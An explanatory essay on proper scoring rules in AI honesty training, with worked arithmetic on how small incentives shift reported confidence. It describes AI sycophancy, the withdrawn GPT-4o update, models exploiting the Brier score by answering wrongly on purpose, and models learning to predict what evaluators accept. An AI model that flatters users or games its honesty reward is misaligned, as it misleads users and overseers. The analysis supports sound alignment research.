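# Weak incentives near the truthful answer in honesty training

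## How honest reports are rewarded and why small errors cost little

In honesty training, developers reward an AI model for reporting what its information supports. In one common method, which comes from weather forecasting, the model states a probability, the developer finds out what was true, and a formula calculates the reward from both. Statisticians have known since the 1950s how to choose the formula so that a truthful report earns the most on average. But the average reward hardly changes near the truthful report, so a model whose reports are slightly off loses almost no reward.

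Suppose a model answers a factual question and then reports a probability q that its answer is right. The developer checks the answer and gives the model a reward that depends on q and the result of the check. The model's belief, p, is the probability that its information supports, for example 0.7. The report is honest when q equals p.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters in this way and measured its calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often it is right. On questions that required combining several passages of text, a version rewarded only for correct answers had an average gap of 0.37 between confidence and success rate. Adding a reward for honest confidence reduced the gap to 0.03 and left accuracy about the same (62.1% against 63.0%). The method therefore removes large errors,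 but the arithmetic below shows why its effect on an error as small as 0.03 is less clear.

An answer is already either right or wrong when the model gives it, but as Damani and colleagues point out in a footnote, a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about a settled fact. The 0.7 can be read as the model getting 700 questions right out of 1,000 that look equally hard to it, and "on average" means across a set like that.

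### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a reward. For a right-or-wrong outcome it consists of two functions: S(q, 1) is the reward when the answer is right and S(q, 0) the reward when it is wrong. A model with belief p that reports q can expect the average score

A(q) = p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no report scores higher on average than one's actual belief, and strictly proper if every other report scores lower.

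Plausible rules can reward exaggeration. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of paying a weather forecaster the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 earns an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by reporting 0.7, but 0.70 by reporting 1.

Two strictly proper rules dominate in practice:

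- The Brier score subtracts the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Its two parts are S(q, 1) = −(1 − q)² and S(q, 0) = −q².
- The log score pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so S(q, 1) = ln q and S(q, 0) = ln(1 − q).

Papers define the Brier score differently, so their figures may not be directly comparable. Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared gaps for both outcomes, "right" and "wrong", so their scores are twice the ones given here.

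The most common reward for training models to reason is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states its confidence separately, this reward ignores it. The effect is worse if the report is the model's probabilities over a list of options. The expected reward is then the probability on the correct option, so the model maximizes it by putting all the probability on one option (*SanSi*, 2026). *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that such training causes overconfidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They trained small language models under a range of reward schemes, and the correctness-only scheme generally left the models most overconfident.

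A proper scoring rule used alone has a different problem, because it can reward wrong answers. An answer with a 0.7 probability of being correct earns an average Brier score of at most −0.21. A model that gives an answer certain to be wrong and reports a probability of 0 scores 0, the highest possible score. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four datasets they tried.

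Damani and colleagues fix this problem by adding 1 to the score for a right answer. The average score for an honest report then becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model does best to give its most probable answer and state its actual chance of being right. The same bonus does not fix the log score, which has no lower limit. Tan and colleagues calculate that a model would still earn more from a deliberately wrong answer when it believes its best answer has less than about a 0.65 chance of being right. With either score, the bonus does not depend on the stated probability q, so it changes which answer scores best but not the penalty for misstating the probability.

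### The cost of a misreport

That cost is the shortfall: the average reward lost by reporting q when the belief is p. For the Brier score it takes one line of algebra. Multiplying out the average score gives

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The first term on the right does not involve the report. The second is zero for an honest report and negative for any other, so the shortfall is (q − p)². At a belief of 0.7 it looks like this:

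| Report q | Error | Average Brier score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | −0.2100 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | −0.2125 | 0.0025 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.2200 | 0.0100 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.2500 | 0.0400 |

If the model's belief is 0.70, reports of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.50 lose as much reward as reports of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90, respectively. Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter, which leaves little incentive to correct small errors. The bonus for a right answer is 1, which is 400 times the loss from reporting 0.75 instead of 0.70. If every report in the Damani experiment had been off by the remaining 0.03, the model would have lost 0.0009 per question.

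### Why other smooth rules are also flat

Under the Brier score, raising the report from 0.70 by a tiny amount d increases the reward by 0.6d when the answer is right and reduces it by 1.4d when the answer is wrong. If the answer is right 70% of the time, the expected gain and the expected loss are both 0.42d, so the expected reward is flat at the honest report. The same holds for any smooth proper scoring rule, because otherwise the model could improve its average reward by moving the report, and the honest report would not be the best one.

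The remainder after the cancellation depends on how sharply the average score bends. G(p) denotes the best achievable average score at belief p, which under a proper rule is the average score of an honest report. In 1971, the mathematician Leonard Savage showed that G is strictly convex for every strictly proper rule, meaning that it bends upward everywhere. Conversely, every strictly convex function produces a strictly proper rule.

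Neyman explains the construction with a drawing. Plot G against probabilities from 0 to 1 and draw the tangent line that touches the curve at the report q. The height of the line at 1 is the reward if the answer is right, and its height at 0 is the reward if the answer is wrong. At the belief p, the height of the line is the average score of a model that believes p and reports q. An honest model would get the height of the curve itself at p. The shortfall is therefore the vertical gap between curve and line:

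shortfall = G(p) − G(q) − (p − q) · G′(q).

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence, and Tan and colleagues call it the "miscalibration penalty" in language-model training. A smooth curve stays close to its tangent near the point where they touch, so the gap there is tiny.

The size of the gap follows from the slope of the average score. With w standing for the second derivative of G, that slope is

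A′(q) = (p − q) · w(q).

It is zero at q = p. Adding up the slopes from the belief to a nearby report gives the approximation on which most later estimates rest:

shortfall ≈ ½ · w(p) · (q − p)².

The curvature w(p) is the steepness of the rule at belief p. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), so w is 2 everywhere and the approximation is exact. For the log score, w is 1/(p(1 − p)), or about 4.8 at a belief of 0.7. At that belief, the formula gives a loss in expected score of 0.0060 for reporting 0.75, close to the exact loss of 0.0064. For reporting 0.90, it gives 0.095 when the exact loss is 0.154, so the approximation is unreliable for large errors. Designers can choose where along the scale a rule is steep, but under any smooth rule the loss from a small error remains roughly proportional to the square of the error.

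Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) caution in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that a strictly proper rule can have zero curvature at isolated reports. At such a point, the formula's approximation gives no usable number, and the maximum is even flatter. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (v. Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) had already made the general observation, describing such maxima as "inevitably quite flat".

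### How training uses the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for individual outputs, not on its average score. The developer has the model produce outputs, assigns each a reward, and adjusts the model to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) gives the usual objective as maximizing the expected reward over the questions in the dataset and the outputs the model samples for them.

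Training starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and has its own habits. For each question, the algorithm samples several outputs. In the method that Damani and colleagues used, it then subtracts the average reward for that question from each output's reward to get the output's advantage. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

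Suppose the model samples four outputs for one question. All four give the same answer, with reports of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The correctness bonus is the same for all of them and drops out of the comparison, which leaves the Brier score to decide:

| Report | Advantage if the answer is right | Advantage if it is wrong | Average at a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 |
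| 0.70 | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 |
| 0.80 | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 |
| 0.90 | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 |

On seven questions out of ten, the update favours the report of 0.90, and on the other three it strongly favours 0.60. The honest report never earns the highest reward on any single question. It does so only on average over many questions, and by just 0.01 over its neighbours, while individual advantages can exceed 0.2. Training therefore has to average out a lot of noise before it reliably favours honesty.

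On average, training on samples moves the model in the right direction. *SanSi* shows this for a model that chooses among listed options and receives 1 if the sampled option is correct and 0 if not, minus the probability it gave that option. The average update is proportional to the gradient of the Brier score, so it points the same way as direct optimisation of the score and also shrinks towards zero near the optimum.

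Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's outputs move away from those of the starting model. Developers use it to keep the model from drifting into odd behaviour in pursuit of reward, but it also makes any bias the model began with harder to remove. The researchers in the Damani experiment trained their model without a KL penalty. Before training, that model had an average gap of 0.53 between its confidence and its success rate on the same questions. If a KL penalty is used, each step towards 0.70 increases the penalty for a model that starts out reporting 0.90, and the last few steps add very little honesty reward.

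### Honest reports and accurate beliefs

A report is honest if it matches the model's belief, whether or not that belief is accurate. A model may report 0.7 because it believes its answers to some kind of question have a 0.7 chance of being right, when only half of them are. Its reports are honest, but under the Brier score they lose an average of 0.04 more per question than reports of 0.5 would. A second model may hold the same belief but have learned to lower its reports to 0.5. Its reports are dishonest in the strict sense, yet they earn the best possible expected score. The reward depends only on reports and outcomes, so the second model gets the same reward as one that believes 0.5 and reports it.

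Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make the same distinction for plain answers, defining a truthful answer as a true one and an honest answer as the one the model itself holds most probable. They prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable model with enough information about its surroundings, which is the best argument for rewarding truth and expecting honesty to follow. However, their main theorem shows that training that selects only for capable behaviour may produce a model that predicts what the evaluator would accept, even when every evaluation during training was correct. Such a model differs from an honest one only on questions the evaluator gets wrong.

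An experiment in *Spilling the Beans* (2025) suggests that it matters whether honesty training matches the facts or the model's beliefs. The researchers taught a model to say, when asked, whether its previous answer had been true, and tested whether this honesty carried over to other situations. One test used hard questions on which the model consistently gave the same false answer, so its belief differed from the facts. Training it on reports that matched the facts mostly eliminated the carry-over. Much but not all of it returned when the reports matched the model's belief instead. The experiment used supervised training on example reports, with no scoring rule, so it is only indirect evidence about rewards.

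### What a flat reward can leave uncorrected

At least three different failures can survive near the top of the curve, and they call for different remedies.

In the simplest kind of small error, the model reports a probability of 0.75 when its estimate is 0.70, perhaps because the starting model was overconfident or because other parts of training reward confident answers. The reports are slightly dishonest, always in the same direction, and each one lowers the expected score by 0.0025.

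An expert can also skip work and still report honestly. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) studies an expert who must predict a coin toss and can first make practice tosses at a fixed cost each. The expert stops when the expected gain from another toss is less than its cost. *Will it Rain Tomorrow?* (Noarov, 2020) derives the approximate value of one more toss after n of them: p(1 − p) · w(p) / (2n²). With the Brier score and a probability of 0.7, this is 0.21/n², or about 0.0005 after 20 tosses. As before, the square arises because one more toss changes the belief only slightly, and a slightly better belief earns only slightly more. A language model that could recheck a calculation is in a similar position if training penalizes long answers. It stops early and truthfully reports a belief that it could have improved.

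The third failure is sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the user seems to want or believe. Suppose one user doubts the answer and the model lowers its report from 0.70 to 0.60. The shortfall is 0.01. Another user is enthusiastic, so the model raises its report to 0.80, with the same shortfall. The two reports average 0.70, so an overall check of confidence against success rate can miss the bias. If human raters reward agreement by more than 0.01, the sycophantic report earns more in total than the honest one. Economists know this as the problem of the expert with a stake in the decision. Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, showed that the convexity of the score limits how far such an expert's report will stray from the belief.

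## Estimating how far a competing pull shifts the report

A model that misreports slightly loses almost no honesty reward, so even a weak reward for misreporting can outweigh the loss. A competing pull is anything else in training that favours an untruthful report, such as a bonus for agreeing with the user. A designer can estimate its effect with a short calculation before training.

Suppose that the honesty reward is the Brier score and that users like to hear that an answer is probably right. The people or the software rating the model's outputs therefore add a bonus of b·q, which grows with the stated probability q. The average total reward at belief p is

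−p(1 − p) − (q − p)² + b·q.

Its slope with respect to q is b − 2(q − p), which is zero at

q = p + b/2.

With b = 0.1, a model whose belief is 0.70 earns the most total reward by reporting 0.75. It loses 0.0025 of honesty reward and gains 0.005 of bonus, for a net gain of 0.0025. Every report between 0.70 and 0.80 earns more in total than the honest one.

The same steps work for any smooth proper scoring rule. The slope of its average score is (p − q)·w(q), where w is the steepness. Adding b and setting the sum to zero gives q − p = b/w(q). Since w changes little over a short distance,

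shift ≈ b / w(p), and honesty reward lost ≈ b² / (2·w(p)).

If the bonus is nonlinear, b is its slope near the truthful report. If the designer multiplies the honesty reward by a reward scale k, the shift falls to b/(k·w(p)). A later section covers the practical limits on raising k.

The shift is proportional to the pull, while the lost reward is proportional to the square of the pull, so the average honesty reward is a poor way to detect the shift. In the example, the loss of 0.0025 is easy to miss among the ordinary fluctuations of a training run.

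### Why a pull of any size moves the optimum

At the honest report, the honesty reward is flat but the bonus is still rising. With b = 0.1, overstating by 0.01 gains 0.001 from the bonus and loses 0.0001 of the honesty reward. A smaller b reduces the gain, but a small enough overstatement still raises the total reward, because the loss shrinks faster than the gain as the overstatement gets smaller. The honest report stays optimal only if the other incentives happen to cancel exactly at that point.

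Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved a version of this for forecasts that influence the event they predict, such as a published prediction of a bank run. A forecast is honest here if it matches the forecaster's belief once the forecast is public. If the influence varies smoothly and is drawn at random from a broad enough distribution, the chance that an honest forecast scores best is zero. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) similarly shows that, with two outcomes, the truthful forecast is not even a local maximum except at a probability of 0.5.

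The error follows the same pattern as b/w. Oesterheld and colleagues bound it by the strength of the influence times the slope of the best achievable score G, divided by the curvature of G. For example, suppose a forecast is scored with the Brier score, and raising it by ten points makes the event one point more likely. At a forecast of 0.70, the pull is 0.1 × (2 × 0.70 − 1) = 0.04. Dividing by the curvature, which is 2, shows that the forecast overstates the event's actual probability by 0.02. In their toy simulations with the quadratic score, errors above 5–10% were common.

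Some pulls are too small to matter. With b = 0.001, the Brier report moves by 0.0005, which no user would notice. Whether a pull matters depends on how large b is compared with w, and a pull can be small compared with the whole reward but not compared with w.

Some competing pulls take effect only when the report reaches a threshold. In Boutilier's example, a mayor moves a ceremony indoors if the forecast probability of rain is high enough, and the forecaster gains if the owner of the banquet hall gets the booking. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and the booking is worth 0.01 to the forecaster on the scale of the Brier score. A forecaster who believes 0.41 will report 0.50, losing 0.0081 to gain 0.01. One who believes 0.39 will report honestly, because reporting 0.50 would lose 0.0121. In general, a fixed bonus c exceeds the expected Brier loss from any misreport smaller than √c, so a bonus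 of only 0.01 can move a report by almost 0.10. The bias affects only forecasters whose beliefs are just below the threshold, so averaging over all forecasts would dilute it.

Boutilier proposes subtracting the expert's stake from the payment, which leaves a proper score. The less precisely the decision maker knows the stake, the more the expert can misreport. In the Brier example, a designer who estimates b at 0.1, with an error of at most 0.02, can subtract 0.1·q from the reward, leaving a shift of at most 0.01.

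### Habits inherited from the starting model

A model can also misreport because it did so before honesty training began, and a KL penalty makes such habits harder to remove. The usual objective with such a penalty is

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model),

where the KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over outputs has moved, and β sets the price of moving.

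The best distribution for this objective has a simple form. Take the starting model's probability for each output, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call the result π* and the rescaling constant Z. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

β·ln Z − β × KL(trained model ‖ π*).

Only the KL term depends on the trained model. It is never negative and equals zero only when the trained model matches π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The derivation does not depend on where the reward comes from, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies it to both human preferences and automatic correctness checks.

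Now suppose that a model's belief is 0.7 on a set of questions that look alike to it, but that its reports before training form a bell curve centred on 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The honesty reward is the Brier score and β is 0.05. The part of the average reward that depends on the report is −(q − 0.7)², so training multiplies the starting curve by exp(−(q − 0.7)²/0.05). That factor is itself a bell curve, centred on 0.7 with a variance of 0.025. The product of two bell curves is a third, whose centre is an average of the other two, weighted by one over each variance. The weights are 1/0.01 = 100 for the starting habit and 1/0.025 = 40 for the honesty reward:

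mean report = (100 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.7) / 140 ≈ 0.84.

Training to the optimum therefore removes less than a third of the bias. With ten times the honesty reward, the second weight becomes 400 and the mean report falls to 0.74. (The starting curve puts about a sixth of its weight above 1, where no report can lie. Cutting it off there lowers the first result by less than 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged.)

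With s for the standard deviation of the starting reports, the general result is

remaining bias = starting bias / (1 + k·w·s²/β).

This is exact for the Brier score apart from the cut-off at 1, and approximate for other rules. The spread matters a great deal because it enters as a square. A model that almost always reports 0.9 gives the reweighting hardly any honest reports to favour, as these results for β = 0.05 show:

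| Standard deviation of starting reports | Mean report after training | Mean with ten times the honesty reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.897 | 0.872 |
| 0.05 | 0.882 | 0.800 |
| 0.10 | 0.843 | 0.740 |

A KL penalty also reduces the shift caused by a competing pull. In the example with a spread of 0.10, adding the agreement bonus of 0.1·q moves the mean report by a further 0.014 with the penalty, compared with 0.05 without it. The penalty is therefore useful when the starting model reports honestly and harmful when it does not, so a designer should measure the starting bias before choosing β.

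Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, left the penalty out when training a model to forecast news events, because it would have traded forecast quality against closeness to the starting model. Even without the penalty, the starting model's habits can persist if training ends too early. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that improvement is slow when the starting model's likely outputs all earn similar rewards, however accurate those rewards are. A model that reports 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 on the same question roughly meets this condition.

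### Evidence that raters reward agreement

For sycophancy, the value of b in the formulas usually comes from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the preference model or reward model, to predict their choices. They then use its score as the reward. If people tend to choose answers that agree with the user, the preference model learns to score agreement more highly.

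In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human comparisons on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A statistical model fitted to these labels and people's choices correctly predicted the preferred answer in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. A single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and people also rewarded truthfulness.

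The standard preference model treats the log-odds of winning as the difference in reward between two answers, so an answer that wins 56% of the time instead of 50% gains ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24 in reward. If a developer added that to a Brier score at equal weight, as a fixed bonus for agreeing, it would offset the expected penalty for a misreport of up to √0.24, or 0.49. Developers choose the weights, so this isn't an estimate for any real system, but it shows that a modest tilt in human choices can be a large pull relative to an honesty reward.

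Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and compared answers that corrected the user with answers that agreed persuasively. The preference model scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowd workers who did not hold the misconception also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The agreeing answers were unusually convincing because the researchers had selected each from 4,096 attempts, so these percentages don't represent everyday use.

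The effect on trained models was mixed. Some forms of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, such as praising work that the user liked. But when the researchers used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three forms they measured declined. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning started, so part of it was inherited, and a KL penalty preserves inherited behavior.

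### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began rolling it back on April 28 because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

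The shift formula shows how this can happen. Suppose three changes each add a pull of 0.04 to a Brier reward. Each alone would move the report by 0.02, which a team might reasonably accept, but together they would move it by 0.06. If the new signals also reduce the weight on the honesty reward by a third, the shift becomes 0.09. This example only illustrates the mechanism, because OpenAI's rewards were not a Brier score and it did not publish the numbers needed for a real estimate. OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment.

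The episode also shows how such a shift can pass review. OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But users' approval was the suspected pull, so measuring approval was unlikely to reveal the shift. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway.

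### How preference training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the KL formula to work out when training increases agreement with a user's false belief. It does so exactly when agreeing answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers, where "high-reward" refers to the weights exp(reward/β). (They use β for the inverse of the quantity here, so their formulas multiply the reward by β.)

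In the simplest case, every agreeing answer earns g more than every correction, and training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(g/β). If g and β are both 0.05, a model that agreed with a false belief 20% of the time before training would agree 40% of the time afterward. One that started at 1% would reach only about 2.7%. This matches the paper's more general result that training has little to amplify if the starting model already answers the same way regardless of the user's opinion.

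Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favour agreement by adding a user's wrong guess, or a challenge to an earlier answer, to factual questions. For each prompt they generated 64 answers under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to correct the user, then scored them with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers from another model increased sycophancy, and the increase grew with the number of answers to choose from. The same procedure reduced sycophancy on the remaining prompts.

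The researchers acknowledge that the difference in scores may partly reflect style, because answers written under instructions to agree may also sound more encouraging. The result still matters for estimating b, because the reward favoured correction on most prompts and an average over all questions would hide the pull on the others. A designer therefore needs separate estimates for different kinds of question.

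Their proposed fix, which is close to Boutilier's, penalizes answers that agree with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement, which is exactly g in the simplest case above. The fix requires reliably detecting agreement and knowing that the belief is false, and the researchers have not tested their minimal version in training.

Collecting more ratings may not remove the pull. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias. Checking whether the raters agree would not reveal it.

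The most recent evidence suggests that the pull in human data is weaker and less uniform than the early work implied. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how strongly answers in three preference datasets validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved it. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more validating, minus the share in which it was less validating, in percentage points:

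| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, crowd workers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, ordinary users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the collection from which Sharma and colleagues drew their pairs, the preference for validation is weaker on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones, where agreeing is correct. The Chatbot Arena figures are more worrying, because people there preferred validation most in a category where the user was wrong. Agreement with a correct user is not a competing pull, so a designer who estimates b from all comparisons together would overstate it for HH-RLHF and understate it for some questions in Chatbot Arena.

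Bhattacharjee and colleagues also studied rewards from an AI judge. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they wrote one set of grading instructions that emphasised it and one that suppressed it, and trained a model with 3 billion parameters on each set. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained to suppress one. The gap grew from 0.34 points after ten steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, so a short pilot run would have understated it. Twenty randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions.

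These studies show that the pull exists and that training can amplify it. They do not measure b relative to a proper honesty reward, because none of them used one in training. A designer has to estimate that ratio for the mix of rewards in use.

### When the problem is not flatness

The estimate b/w assumes a small pull. Under the Brier score, a bonus of 0.6·q raises the report for a belief of 0.7 to 1. Every higher belief also produces a report of 1, so users can no longer tell a 70% chance from a 95% chance. The honesty reward lost at a belief of 0.7 is 0.09, 36 times the loss in the first example. The honesty reward is no longer flat that far from the truth. It penalizes the misreport, but the added bonus exceeds the penalty, so the first step should be to reduce or remove the bonus.

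Grading errors cause a different failure. Suppose a model answers some kind of question correctly 70% of the time, but the grader also accepts a third of the wrong answers. The grader then marks 80% of the answers as correct, so a report of 0.80 earns the highest average Brier reward. A model that honestly reports 0.70 loses 0.01 per question on average. Multiplying the reward by ten leaves the best report at 0.80 and raises the penalty for honesty to 0.10. Increasing the honesty reward therefore helps distinguish the two problems, because it shrinks a bias caused by a competing pull but not one caused by the grader.

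To promote social harmony, one grading instruction in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". No scoring rule can fix that instruction. The developer has to correct it, find a grader that knows the truth, or use a reward that does not depend on approval. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used a peer-based reward of this last kind in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, and cut a model's answer changes under user pressure from 23% to 4%.

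## Choosing a scoring rule by where it is steep

A competing pull with slope b moves a report by about b/w(p). If the designer cannot remove the pull, a rule with more steepness w at the relevant beliefs will reduce the shift. The usual rules differ a lot in this respect. Besides the Brier and log scores there is a third classic rule, the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²). Gneiting and Raftery list the best achievable average score G for all three, and differentiating it twice gives the steepness:

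| Belief p | Brier: 2 | Log: 1/(p(1 − p)) | Spherical: (p² + (1 − p)²)^(−3/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 4.0 | 2.83 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 4.8 | 2.26 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 11.1 | 1.35 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 101 | 1.03 |
| 1.00 | 2 | unlimited | 1.00 |

Suppose raters give a small bonus for sounding sure, with a slope of 0.02 in the reported probability. At a belief of 0.5, the bonus raises the report by 0.010 under the Brier score, 0.005 under the log score and 0.007 under the spherical score. At a belief of 0.9, the shift is still 0.010 under the Brier score, but it falls to 0.002 under the log score and grows to about 0.015 under the spherical score. The shifts for beliefs below 0.5 mirror those for beliefs above it.

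The difference between the Brier and log scores is largest for near-certain claims. A model that assigns a claim a probability of 0.99 but reports 0.999 understates the chance of error tenfold. Its expected loss from misreporting is 0.00008 under the Brier score and 0.014 under the log score, about 170 times as much.

Because the log score gets steeper towards 1, it also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. At a belief of 0.9, reporting 0.95 adds 0.021 to the expected penalty, while reporting 0.85 adds 0.011. Under the Brier score, either report adds 0.0025. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) reports that Savage showed that only the Brier score and its rescaled versions add the same penalty when belief and report are swapped.

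These figures depend on the units of the reward, since doubling a rule's rewards doubles its steepness. In the table, the log score is at least twice as steep as the Brier score everywhere, but its rewards also cover a wider range. Bickel rescales the rules so that full confidence in the right answer earns 1 and a report of 0.5 earns 0. On that scale, the Brier score has a constant steepness of 8, while the log score's steepness rises from 5.8 at a belief of 0.5 to 16 at 0.9. The log score is flatter than the Brier score for beliefs between about 0.24 and 0.76.

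### The steepness budget

If the designer also limits the worst reward, there is a limit on total steepness. In the tangent construction, the reward for a right answer is G(q) + (1 − q)·G′(q), so it rises at the rate (1 − q)·w(q) as the report increases. The reward for a wrong answer is G(q) − q·G′(q), which falls at the rate q·w(q). Adding up each rate from q = 0 to q = 1 gives the full range of that reward. If neither range may exceed 1,

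∫ (1 − q)·w(q) dq ≤ 1 and ∫ q·w(q) dq ≤ 1.

Adding the two inequalities gives

∫ w(q) dq ≤ 2.

*U-Calibration* (2023) gives the same limit in different units. It shows how to build any proper rule with scores between −1 and 1 from V-shaped rules whose weights total at most 2. Each V-shaped rule has all its steepness at one probability.

The Brier score uses all the steepness its range allows and spreads it evenly, so its steepness is 2 everywhere. Any other rule with the same range must be flatter than that somewhere, so the Brier score gives the best guarantee to a designer who does not know where the model's beliefs will lie. The spherical score also has a total steepness of 2, but it is steeper in the middle and flatter near the ends.

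A designer who knows more can concentrate the total steepness in a narrow range. Spreading all of it evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 gives a steepness of 10 there, which makes a small shift a fifth as large as it would be under the Brier score. The total available is smaller away from the middle, because the reward for one outcome reaches its limit before the reward for the other. If the average position of the steepness is m, the total is at most 1 divided by the larger of m and 1 − m. A rule with all its steepness spread evenly between 0.8 and 1 can therefore reach a steepness of only about 5.6.

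Concentrating the steepness in one region is also risky, because a report that gets past that region loses no more honesty reward as it moves further from the belief. For example, with the rule that has a steepness of 10 between 0.4 and 0.6, a belief of 0.55 and an agreement bonus of 0.1·q, moving the report from 0.55 to 0.60 lowers the honesty reward by 0.0125. Moving it from 0.60 to 1 doesn't lower the honesty reward any further, and the full move from 0.55 to 1 adds 0.045 to the bonus. The model therefore gets the most reward by reporting 1, whereas under the Brier score it would report 0.60.

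The budget does not apply to the unclipped log score, because its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, but in practice developers clip it. Turtel and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, kept every probability between 0.001 and 0.999, so the worst possible log score was about −6.9. Between those limits the total steepness is 13.8, exactly twice the range of the score, as the budget requires. Dividing the clipped score by 6.9 to fit a range of 1 leaves a steepness of only 0.58 at a belief of 0.5, compared with 2 for the Brier score. The scaled log score is steeper than the Brier score only for beliefs below about 0.08 or above about 0.92.

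*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training forecasting agents, notes that a log score with a floor on its probabilities is no longer exactly proper. Suppose a program raises any probability below 0.001 to 0.001 before taking the logarithm and leaves the others alone. A model that believes an event has probability 0.0005 should then report 0. If the event happens, both reports score ln 0.001, but if it doesn't, reporting 0 scores ln 1 instead of ln 0.9995. Clipping the report itself, as Turtel and colleagues did, avoids this incentive to exaggerate, but all reports beyond the limit still get the same score.

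### Placing the steepness

Where a scoring rule should be steep depends on how people will use the reports. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its stated probability is above a threshold t. Accepting a right answer gains 1 − t, accepting a wrong one loses t, and rejecting an answer gains nothing. For example, if accepting a wrong answer loses nine times as much as accepting a right one gains, t is 0.9. Accepting an answer that has probability p of being right gains p − t on average, so a model that believes p < t but reports q > t causes an average loss of t − p.

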